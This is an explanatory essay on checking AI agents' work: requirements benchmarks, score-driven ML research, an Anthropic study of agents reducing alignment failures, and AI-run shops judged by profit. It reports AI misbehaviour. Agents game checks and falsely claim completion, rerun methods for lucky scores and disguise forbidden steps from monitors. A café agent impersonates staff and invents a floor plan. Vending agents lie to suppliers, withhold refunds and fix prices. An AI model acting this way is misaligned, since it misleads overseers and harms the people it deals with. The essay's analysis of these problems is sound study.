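*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) comes closest to testing which errors remain after ordinary tests. The researchers gave coding agents the specification of a small missile-defence program that 27 human programmers had implemented for a 1986 experiment. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, AI model and programming language, kept the 48 programs that passed 200 random tests, and ran each on a million more.

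On average, a program failed 387 of the million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, whereas independent mistakes would have produced about 115. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard to follow.

They also let the programs vote in groups of three. The average number of failures fell to 131, and 68% of the groups had none. Voting is a useful outcome check that needs no answer key. But if the mistakes had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once in a million cases. Voting can't correct a misreading that two of the three programs share.

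The experiment supports the idea that a specification's weak points account for much of the failure that remains after testing. It doesn't show that their share is growing. The human programmers of 1986 also tended to fail on the same inputs, and some of the difficulty was in the geometry, which an agent can get wrong even when it understands what the author wanted.

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on incomplete requests. Their 100 tasks come from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent first questions a simulated client, an AI model that has the full requirements. The researchers then continue the run with two copies of the agent. One builds the software without further help, and the software must pass every acceptance test. The other answers roughly five questions about what the client wanted, and a model compares its answers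 with reference answers. The copies are separate so that the questions don't give the builder hints.

The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67 of 100 tasks, and the weakest passed 39. Astra scored 87.5% on the questions about requirements. With five questions per task, that is equivalent to missing one requirement completely in about six of every ten tasks. Some of Astra's 33 failures may have begun as misunderstandings of the requirements, although the overall scores don't show how many.

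Across the nine models, those that understood the requirements better also delivered more working software, with a correlation of 0.89. This is evidence against assuming that the number of requirements errors stays at 20 as AI improves.

Real clients would probably be harder to work with, because the simulated client always had an answer and another model checked each reply before the agent saw it. GPT-6 Astra also identified the requirements in the original conversations, which might have given it an advantage. When clients in those conversations revealed requirements after their first request, an average of 69% of these came up in the first quarter of the conversation. An agent that asks good questions at the start could get most of them, but some of the rest may have depended on the client seeing work in progress.

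Agents still make many mistakes that can't be blamed on the specification. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built and improved other agents, and none came close to meeting the requirements. Some fitted their work to the examples they could see, wrote code that looked complete but did little, or claimed without support to have finished. Some of these failures amount to gaming the check.

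The claim that requirements errors make up a growing share of failures is therefore an inference. To measure that share, researchers would have to give successive models the same tasks, at several lengths, and sort the failures by cause, which neither Ron and colleagues nor Li and colleagues did. But Li and colleagues link each question about a requirement to the tests for that requirement, so repeating their experiment with later models could show whether misunderstandings cause a growing share of failures.

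### Asking, showing and getting approval

Rather than guess, agents can ask questions, build a quick prototype, or draft a specification and have the client approve it before they start. *ClarEval* (2026) makes clear coding problems ambiguous, for example by describing the data but not what to do with it, and tests whether agents ask for clarification. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) concerns whether they know when to ask for help, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains them to ask more useful questions with less burden on the user.

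In a long task, a client who takes five minutes over each of 100 open choices will spend more than eight hours answering, so the agent has to work out which choices matter. Missing information is easy to notice when a request has no goal, but harder to notice when the requirements look complete, as Ariane 5's did.

Prototypes help with requirements that clients recognise only when they see the result. The agent could merge a sample of real customer records and show the client 20 of the merges. If couples with a shared address account for 5% of merges, the 20 have a 64% chance of including at least one, which the client will probably notice. If they account for 1%, the chance is only 18%. AI makes it practical to build several prototypes, but somebody still has to look at each one, and rare cases can stay hidden until the software is in use.

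A draft specification also takes time to read, and clients can more easily object to what it contains than notice what it leaves out. The people responsible for Ariane 5 had discussed the trajectory and agreed to omit it, so another round of approval might have changed nothing. An agent could have done more by running the old software on the new trajectory without being asked. For Mars Polar Lander, the gap might have been exposed by comparing the spacecraft's requirements with the programmers' document line by line, which is tedious for people but well suited to AI.

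Some requirements don't exist yet when the work begins. Boehm, in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, advised engineers to validate continuously rather than only at the end, and the reports that Lutz and Mikulski studied suggest that validation should continue even after delivery. In 11 of the critical in-flight cases, engineers had to add a software requirement after launch. Four of these requirements compensated for failed or worn hardware, such as a damaged solar panel. The other seven followed events nobody had planned for, including a burst of debris that temporarily blinded a spacecraft. Even the best-informed client could not have told an agent about these requirements before launch.

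## Machine learning research checked by a score

Some machine learning research aims only to improve one number, such as how long a model takes to train, how many test questions it answers correctly or how well it predicts text. The usual measure of text prediction is the loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that come next. A program can compute any of these numbers without anyone reading the researcher's code.

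The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest of this kind, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time on standard hardware. According to The Decoder, they cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in 82 recorded steps, or about 4% per step. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement now costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. When gains are this small and expensive, it matters a lot whether a measured 1% improvement is real.

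### Benchmarks made from research tasks

The website Kaggle runs competitions in which an organiser publishes a dataset, holds back some of the answers, and ranks contestants by how well they predict them. In one, contestants predicted how quickly mRNA vaccines break down. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past competitions into a test for AI agents. Kaggle often keeps the held-back answers private, and in those cases the researchers made a new test set, usually from a tenth of the public data. An agent has 24 hours and one graphics processor to produce a file of predictions. A program scores the file and compares the result with the scores of the original human contestants. The agent wins a medal if it would have placed high enough, which means the top 10% in a competition with 1,000 teams or more. The best agent of 2024, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals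 in 16.9% of the competitions.

METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, has seven tasks. One is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further) without changing the result. Each task comes with a starting solution that scores 0 and an expert's reference solution that scores 1. Better solutions can score above 1. METR had 61 human experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the humans. But the humans gained more from extra time, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents.

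Models have improved a lot since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Models also make better use of long runs now. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 unattended runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun that focuses on optimisers, the rules that adjust a model's weights during training. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, scored 3,010 after 24 hours and 2,726 after 8.7 days, where lower is better.

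People also work faster with the newer models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight.

The effect on the speed of research as a whole is harder to establish. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted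 most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early results on a test called InnovationEval that it can't. Both claims could be right, since a tool can double the speed of research and still need people to direct it. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on real jobs from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original collection.

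### What a good score can hide

Data leakage happens when training gives a model information about the test that it wouldn't have in real use. If a model gets 80% of new questions right but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test questions from its training data, it will score 84% on the test. Leakage can also come through the inputs. A model that predicts who has high blood pressure will look excellent if one of its inputs is whether the patient takes blood-pressure medicine.

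Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, surveyed this problem in 2023 and found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. They collected errors that other researchers had already noticed, so the survey shows that leakage is widespread but not what share of papers have it. They also examined several papers claiming that complex machine learning models predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Once they corrected the leakage, the complex models did no better.

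As with SWE-bench Verified, the agent's model may also have seen the answers in training. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4's base model could reproduce several rows of one Kaggle dataset. To test whether such exposure affected results, they rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to make them hard to recognise. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of the disguised competitions and 8.5% of the originals. This is reassuring about GPT-4o, but it isn't evidence about later models.

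When a researcher scores many variants of a method on the same test questions and keeps the best, its score is likely to be too high, even if no one has seen the answers, because some variants will happen to suit those questions. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score on a random set of 200 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, and running it again on the same questions repeats much of the error. Kaggle therefore has a public leaderboard, where contestants can see their scores during the competition, and a private one that uses different data. Chan and colleagues used the private leaderboard because they saw that submissions sometimes overfitted to the public one.

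A lucky random seed can also produce a winner. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the model's initial weights and the order of the data, so the same code gives a slightly different score with a different seed. Unlike a lucky set of questions, a lucky seed is easy to detect by rerunning the code with other seeds.

Suppose an agent tries 100 variants of a training method, all exactly as good as the original, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of 100 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring variant will look about 1.25 points better than the original.

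| Equally good variants tried | Average apparent gain of the best |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 0.77 points |
| 100 | 1.25 points |
| 1,000 | 1.62 points |

Noise can also hide a real improvement. If one of the 100 variants is truly half a point better than the other 99, it has only about an 8% chance of coming first and about a 40% chance of being in the top ten. The agent could rerun the top ten with ten new seeds each, which doubles the total number of runs and reduces the noise in each variant's average to 0.16 points. That would identify most of the variants that ranked high by luck, but it wouldn't recover a good variant that missed the top ten.

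Even a real difference may only show that the baseline, the existing method used for comparison, was weak. Researchers usually tune their own method carefully and often tune the baseline less. In 2025, Kaiyue Wen, David Hall and colleagues tested earlier papers' claims that new optimisers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard optimiser. When they tuned AdamW as carefully as its rivals, the best new optimisers were about 1.4 times as fast on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Much of the claimed gain had come from poor tuning of AdamW. An agent that tested the optimisers only on small models would not have seen the remaining advantage shrink as models got larger.

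Unequal computing time has a similar effect. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of the MLE-bench competitions with 24 hours for each and 11.8% with 100 hours. When o1-preview had eight attempts at each competition, at least one attempt won a medal in 34.1% of competitions, about twice its rate with a single attempt. The higher rate assumes someone can identify the best attempt, but the agent software Chan and colleagues used sometimes replaced a medal-winning solution with a worse one. METR proposes comparing agents and people by total cost, including model fees, computing for experiments and human labour, and finding the budget above which people give better value.

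Finally, the score may not measure what the researcher wants. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test of whether it refuses harmful ones. The problem is less obvious in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score measures how much of the performance gap between the two models the method closes, with 1 meaning that the strong model does as well as one trained on the correct answers. Anthropic reports that the agents reached 0.97 on a set of chat data after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But the aim of such research is to supervise future models on questions where people don't have the correct answers. The researchers needed those answers to compute the score, so they still needed other evidence that the method would work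 on questions without them.

### AI agents against ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) guarded against several of these problems. The study used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. These included sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees, and deception, in which a model under pressure contradicts what it states in neutral conditions. They also included making up facts, leaking private information, and obeying harmful requests that use a trick known as a jailbreak.

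Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The agents shared their results and code. They knew which benchmarks they had to improve but never saw the test questions. One further benchmark was hidden from them. Their briefing didn't identify it, and the operating system blocked their access to its files.

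For each benchmark, the evaluator computed

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

where 1 is a perfect score. On one benchmark for made-up facts, the original model scored 0.577. Raising that to 0.8 would close about 53% of the gap. The evaluator then took the geometric mean over the three to five benchmarks for each failure. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't do well by improving one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

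The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This check was rather weak, because each test had only 200 or 300 questions and a method failed only if the confidence intervals before and after training didn't overlap, which required a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but not a smaller loss. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten of the winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop is within its margin of error, but if training had no real effect, ten drops out of ten would be as unlikely as ten heads in a row. The ten results aren't independent, because the tests used the same questions each time and some runs shared a starting model. Even so, the methods probably made the models somewhat worse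 at following instructions.

Agents raised the score steadily on all ten failures. For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

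The contest was unequal, and Chen and colleagues treat it that way. The agents saw their scores and tried again, while the researchers submitted an idea once and never learned how it did. The geometric mean made having only one attempt a particular disadvantage, because one neglected benchmark reduces the whole score to zero, and a researcher who saw that could have tried to fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it is biased upwards for the same reason as the best of 100 equal variants, though the bias is smaller when the methods differ in quality.

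For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure, and they differed mainly in refinements. Much of the difference between 20% and 85% may therefore come from the agents having many chances to refine the idea. That is still an advantage for the agents, because their attempts are cheap. At $4 per agent per hour in model fees, five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, plus the cost of the graphics processors. One researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200.

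Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they start from a human idea. They gave one human idea to each of 30 new agent runs and let the agents in 30 other runs choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Agents in both groups could read the same published research, so the experiment shows only that one more human idea added little to that research.

### Did the improvements transfer?

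The hidden benchmark is the best test of whether a fix works beyond the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve, because the agents' search never used it. On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark too. Chen and colleagues then applied one leading method per failure to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement held. They also found that agents working on only one benchmark did not produce a fix that generalised, so the variety of benchmarks mattered.

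Chen and colleagues also tested the models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation and an AI judge scores the worst behaviour. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every type of failure and length of conversation. The researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to test this way, but they hadn't selected anything on Petri, so these results are free of the selection effect. The results do depend on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both invented the scenarios and judged the behaviour.

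The researchers also tried a task closer to what an AI company would want. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 itself. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on the alignment score. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. The result is impressive for so little data, but the agent was optimising its Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

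Some agents cheated, and Chen and colleagues excluded the 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) that AI monitors flagged. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others built training data to imitate a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. Of the flagged methods, only a lucky rerun ever reached the top three on a leaderboard. The agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, though, and we can't tell from the flagged cases how many the monitors missed.

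### What "well-characterized" leaves out

The qualifier "well-characterized" in the paper's title is important, though a blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits it. For each of the ten failures, other researchers had already defined the behaviour and built ways to measure it. Chen and colleagues then inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each benchmark before using it, to confirm that the answers were right and that the questions provoked the intended behaviour. The agents' results could be scored without a human reader because people had done this reading beforehand.

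Nobody can do that for a failure they haven't noticed. Tests can also miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a test with 200 conversations has about a 2% chance of catching it. Some failures may appear only when an agent has been working for days. An agent can try hundreds of fixes when each takes half an hour to train and minutes to score, but far fewer when each needs several long runs to evaluate. Chen and colleagues worry that progress on alignment could therefore fall behind capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

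For each of the ten failures, the hidden benchmark tested transfer to new situations, but always with the same mechanism as the other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues think a model that lies under pressure needs a different fix from one that lies because it was instructed to, and they didn't test whether a fix for one helps with the other. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

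The study also leaves out alignment research that has no agreed measure of success. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated work on such problems could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A company might then be wrongly confident that a model was safe. Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a reason for starting with failures they could measure.

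### Which remedies need a reader

Most of the ways a score can mislead have a remedy that a computer can largely carry out:

| Problem | Remedy | What a person still has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leakage | Test on fresh data | Whether the new data is really independent |
| Selection on one test set | Score the winner once on data nobody used to choose it | Little |
| Lucky seed | Rerun with new seeds | Little |
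| Weak baseline | Tune the baseline just as carefully | Which baseline is the strongest |
| Unequal compute | Give every method the same budget | What counts towards the budget |
| Wrong metric | Add other tests and read some outputs | What the work is for |
| Gain only at small scale | Repeat on larger models | Whether "larger" is large enough |

Reruns are the simplest check, and the rules of the NanoGPT speedrun require them. A contestant has to submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average loss meets the target. Repeating an experiment on a much larger model also requires no reading, but it can cost more than all the small experiments together.

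Ablations help researchers find out why a method works by removing one part at a time and seeing whether the score falls. They would be useful for the methods in Chen and colleagues' study, which agents made more complicated as the search went on, though complexity had little to do with the score among methods from the same stage. Because scores are noisy, ablations can take many runs. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, showing that a part contributes 0.2 points takes about 50 runs with it and 50 without. Chen and colleagues ran each ablation of their own set-up only once. Removing the forum where agents shared results reduced the score from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature review reduced it from 29.4% to 20.7%. The complete set-up scored 23.3% in one comparison and 29.4% in the other, a difference about as large as the forum's apparent effect, so Chen and colleagues are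 right to call these results only suggestive.

Reading the code can catch a leak or a disguised shortcut that reruns would repeat. A person who spent half an hour on each of the 1,601 methods would need about 800 hours, so Chen and colleagues had AI monitors read the code before each training run and compare it with the agent's written description. A person could still read the ten winning methods in 20 hours, at two hours each, however many methods the agents had tried.

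The winning code doesn't show how many losing variants came before it. In 2025, Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah tested two automated research systems for data leakage, misuse of metrics, convenient choices of benchmark and selective reporting of results. They found several of these faults, which were much easier to detect with the code and full logs than from the finished paper alone. A reader therefore needs the record of the whole search, or at least a reliable count of the attempts.

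Reading matters even more when the research question has no score attached. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, argues that most evaluations of AI research miss this because they stick to narrow tasks with easily checked answers. Two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail, but the graders had already spent months on the same questions, so few other readers could have judged the answers as well.

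## Businesses run by AI agents and judged by money

Running a shop is also open-ended work, but profit provides a ready-made score. An owner can give an agent some money, wait a year and check the bank balance. The balance reflects every decision the agent made, including many that nobody would have thought to test, and the owner doesn't have to read about any of them. Profit therefore looks like an ideal outcome check for very long tasks. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that studies how AI agents behave over long periods, has tried it with agents running simulated businesses, office vending machines, a shop and a café.

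### Vending machines, simulated and real

In Andon Labs' simulation Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, sets prices, and deals with late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's final balance, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human player could reach about $63,000.

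That gap is hard to interpret. The best strategy is apparently to talk suppliers into giving away stock for almost nothing and then sell only high-margin items, such as family-sized bags of Doritos. Wiblin thinks a sensible human would work this out, and the models don't. But an agent could get rich this way without being any better at running a real shop.

Anthropic tested an AI agent on a real business in early 2025. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. It chose the stock, set the prices and took requests from staff. It lost money, most steeply when it bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also didn't take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius,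 which is consistent with the shop's losses. But nobody could have learned from the balance alone why the shop lost money, or that Claudius had claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and more machines, some in New York and London. Weekly losses mostly stopped. An employee proposed a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides settling the difference in January. The agents were ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. If onions had fallen to $0.50, the accounts would have shown a $60 gain.

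### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses open to the public. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, and told it to open a store and make a profit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, prices, opening hours and staff.

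The shop, Andon Market, had $94,000 when it opened in April and $64,000 in early July. In roughly its first four months, it sold about 800 products for $25,000, spent $26,000 on AI computing, and had just under $62,000 left, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. By mid-September the balance was about $60,000, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

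These figures probably understate the loss. If all the revenue went into Luna's account, the shop had spent about $63,000, or $37,000 excluding AI computing. Luna hired two full-time workers, whose pay for four months at San Francisco's minimum wage of just over $19 an hour would be about $26,000. That leaves $11,000 for stock, fittings and four months' rent in an expensive neighbourhood, which is hard to believe. Andon Labs formally employs the workers (Fortune, 2026), so their wages may not come out of Luna's budget. Someone using the balance as a check would first need to find out which costs it includes.

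The Stockholm café is even harder to score. It opened in mid-April under an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini and managed human baristas. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that it took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,659, in two weeks. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that in May less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, though much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs. Wiblin says the café started with $18,000 and was down to $2,000 within two months. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Gemini lost $6,000, presumably excluding set-up costs, before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model. Depending on what one counts, the café boomed, lost $6,000 or lost $16,000 in its first few months.

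None of these numbers reflects how Mona dealt with the authorities. It invented a floor plan for its outdoor seating application. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and when told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. Ordinary mistakes barely show in the numbers either. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, recounts that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The eggs cost much less than the usual difference between a good day and a bad one.

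### How long a small improvement takes to show

Suppose an owner wants to know whether an agent sells more than a human manager. Each of them gets one of two identical shops, where daily sales vary with a standard deviation of 30% of their average. The agent is in fact 5% better. The time both shops have to run is

days = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30% / 5%)² ≈ 565

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the two managers are equally good. The 0.84 gives the owner an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Because the last term is squared, halving the improvement makes the wait four times as long:

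| True improvement in sales | Days needed in each shop |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 36 |
| 10% | 142 |
| 5% | 565 |
| 1% | about 14,100 (39 years) |

The calculation assumes that each day is independent of the others. Neighbouring days often share the weather or a holiday, which lengthens the wait. Adjusting for predictable patterns, such as busy Saturdays, shortens it.

Profit varies more than sales relative to its average, because rent and wages stay the same on a slow day. Say each shop sells $1,000 of goods a day, keeps $400 after paying suppliers, and has fixed costs of $350. Its profit averages $50 a day, with a standard deviation of $120. A manager who improves profit by 5% adds $2.50 a day, and the owner would need about 99 years to be reasonably sure of noticing.

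Large companies have the same trouble even with far more data. In 2015 the economists Randall Lewis and Justin Rao published an analysis of 25 field experiments on online advertising by major US retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, enough to include both losing half the money and making a 50% profit. The intervals are so wide because most people buy nothing from a given shop in a given week and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation of one person's spending is commonly about ten times the average. With that ratio in the formula above, detecting a 5% rise in sales takes about 630,000 people in each group. An advert that costs a few cents per person can pay for itself with a much smaller rise, which takes millions more people to detect.

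A shop's daily sales combine many customers' purchases, so they are much steadier than one person's purchases. But someone running a single shop doesn't have the random assignment that Lewis and Rao had.

### Season, location and help

After 565 days, the owner of the two shops may know that one sells more, but the manager is only one possible reason. One street may be busier, a competitor may have closed nearby, or customers may visit a shop because they have heard that an AI runs it.

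Comparing one shop before and after a change can also mislead. If the café's new GPT agent does better than Gemini did, the reason may be that it inherited furniture, baristas and suppliers that Gemini had to find and pay for, or that more of its run fell in summer. Correcting for these differences takes someone who knows the café, so the check would then require expert reading.

Profits rose between the two phases of Project Vend, but no one can tell from the accounts how much each of several changes contributed. Anthropic changed the model, let Claudius see what it had paid for each item, and gave it a web browser and a customer database. It also added an agent to design merchandise and another, named Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made some of the metal cubes profitable, and the staff got tired of pressing for discounts. Anthropic thinks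 that making Claudius follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before quoting them, was among the most useful changes, and that the business may have made money in spite of Cash. Both are plausible judgments by people who watched the agents work, but the experiment couldn't test them.

The effect of human help is especially hard to subtract from a business's financial results. Luna wanted no price tags in the shop, so that customers would have to phone it to ask what anything cost, but the staff labelled the goods anyway. Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one worker turned up late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended letting the worker go only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. Felix Carson, a clerk, told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist.

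The set-up can also reduce an agent's sales. SFGate's reporter wanted to buy a soda from Carson but had to order it from Luna by telephone, which took longer and led to a misunderstanding about lollipops. A human manager would probably also have lost some sales under a rule that customers order by telephone.

One partial solution is to charge the agent for help. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven office vending machines whose agents could, for a fee, ask people to restock the machines or place orders. The balance then includes the cost of that labour, but not of help the agent never asked for, such as a clerk quietly ignoring a bad instruction.

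### Waiting for the result

A new employee or a reputation for fair dealing can take months to pay off. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give such delays an important place in a theory of how AI will change the economy. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The cost of having an agent do a task falls quickly, as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates.
2. The cost of checking the work falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience and on how long feedback takes to arrive.
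3. Agents can therefore do a growing range of work that people can't afford to check.
4. Competition pushes companies to use that work anyway, since they keep the savings while other people bear part of the risk.

Catalini and colleagues expect the problem to be worst for long projects, where running the agent may cost almost nothing and checking its work may be infeasible. As evidence, they note that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can check in seconds. This fits their theory, but a simpler possible explanation is that early models couldn't do anything longer.

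The second step needs the most scrutiny because it combines two different burdens. Reading takes an expert's time, while waiting takes nobody's time but can lose the owner money until the result is known. Andon Market's balance fell by about $10,000 a month at first. At that rate, waiting a year would cost about $120,000, more than the whole budget. An owner can limit this loss by deciding in advance how much to put in, as Andon Labs did. That works for a shop but works badly for a bridge or a drug, where the loss can be enormous and fall on people who never agreed to the experiment.

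Another part of the theory is that checking stays slow and laborious because of human limits. That has turned out to be wrong in some fields, since Lean checks proofs that no person could read in full. In others, the delay comes from waiting for events that better checking can't speed up, such as a shop's one Christmas season a year.

Long tasks do not always bring slow feedback, either. The agent that rebuilt gotree did work that would take a person weeks, and tests could check the result immediately. The delay depends on when the consequences appear, and those of a five-minute decision may take years. The argument is therefore strong only for work with slow consequences, however long the work itself takes.

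Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI checkers to get around the second step creates false confidence when the checkers share the blind spots of the agents they check. Project Vend provides a little evidence for this. Seymour Cash, the agent meant to impose discipline on Claudius, ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that it had many of the same weaknesses. Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

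Delay may become more of a problem as agents get faster. If each price change takes 90 days to show its full effect, an agent that changes its prices once a day will have made 90 changes before the full effect of the first is clear. An agent that makes ten changes a day will have made 900, and nobody will be able to tell which of them worked.

### Profit at someone else's expense

Profit leaves out the losses an agent causes other people, and more time and data can't fix that. An agent can raise its profit by making others poorer, and in simulations it often tries. At the end of its simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 listed not paying refunds as a strategy that had saved it hundreds of dollars, according to Claude World. It also got a 40% price cut from a supplier after saying it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it had been buying from competitors. If it bought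 300 items a month at $1 each before the discount, the lie would be worth $120 a month. An honest negotiation that won the same discount would look identical in the accounts.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. It also made pricing agreements with its rivals and broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. After breaking a truce with Kimi K3, it kept quiet for a week while both competitors kept undercutting Kimi K3.

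But cheating doesn't always win in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing in five Arena runs, yet it finished behind both competitors. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, beat Claude Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which relays a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

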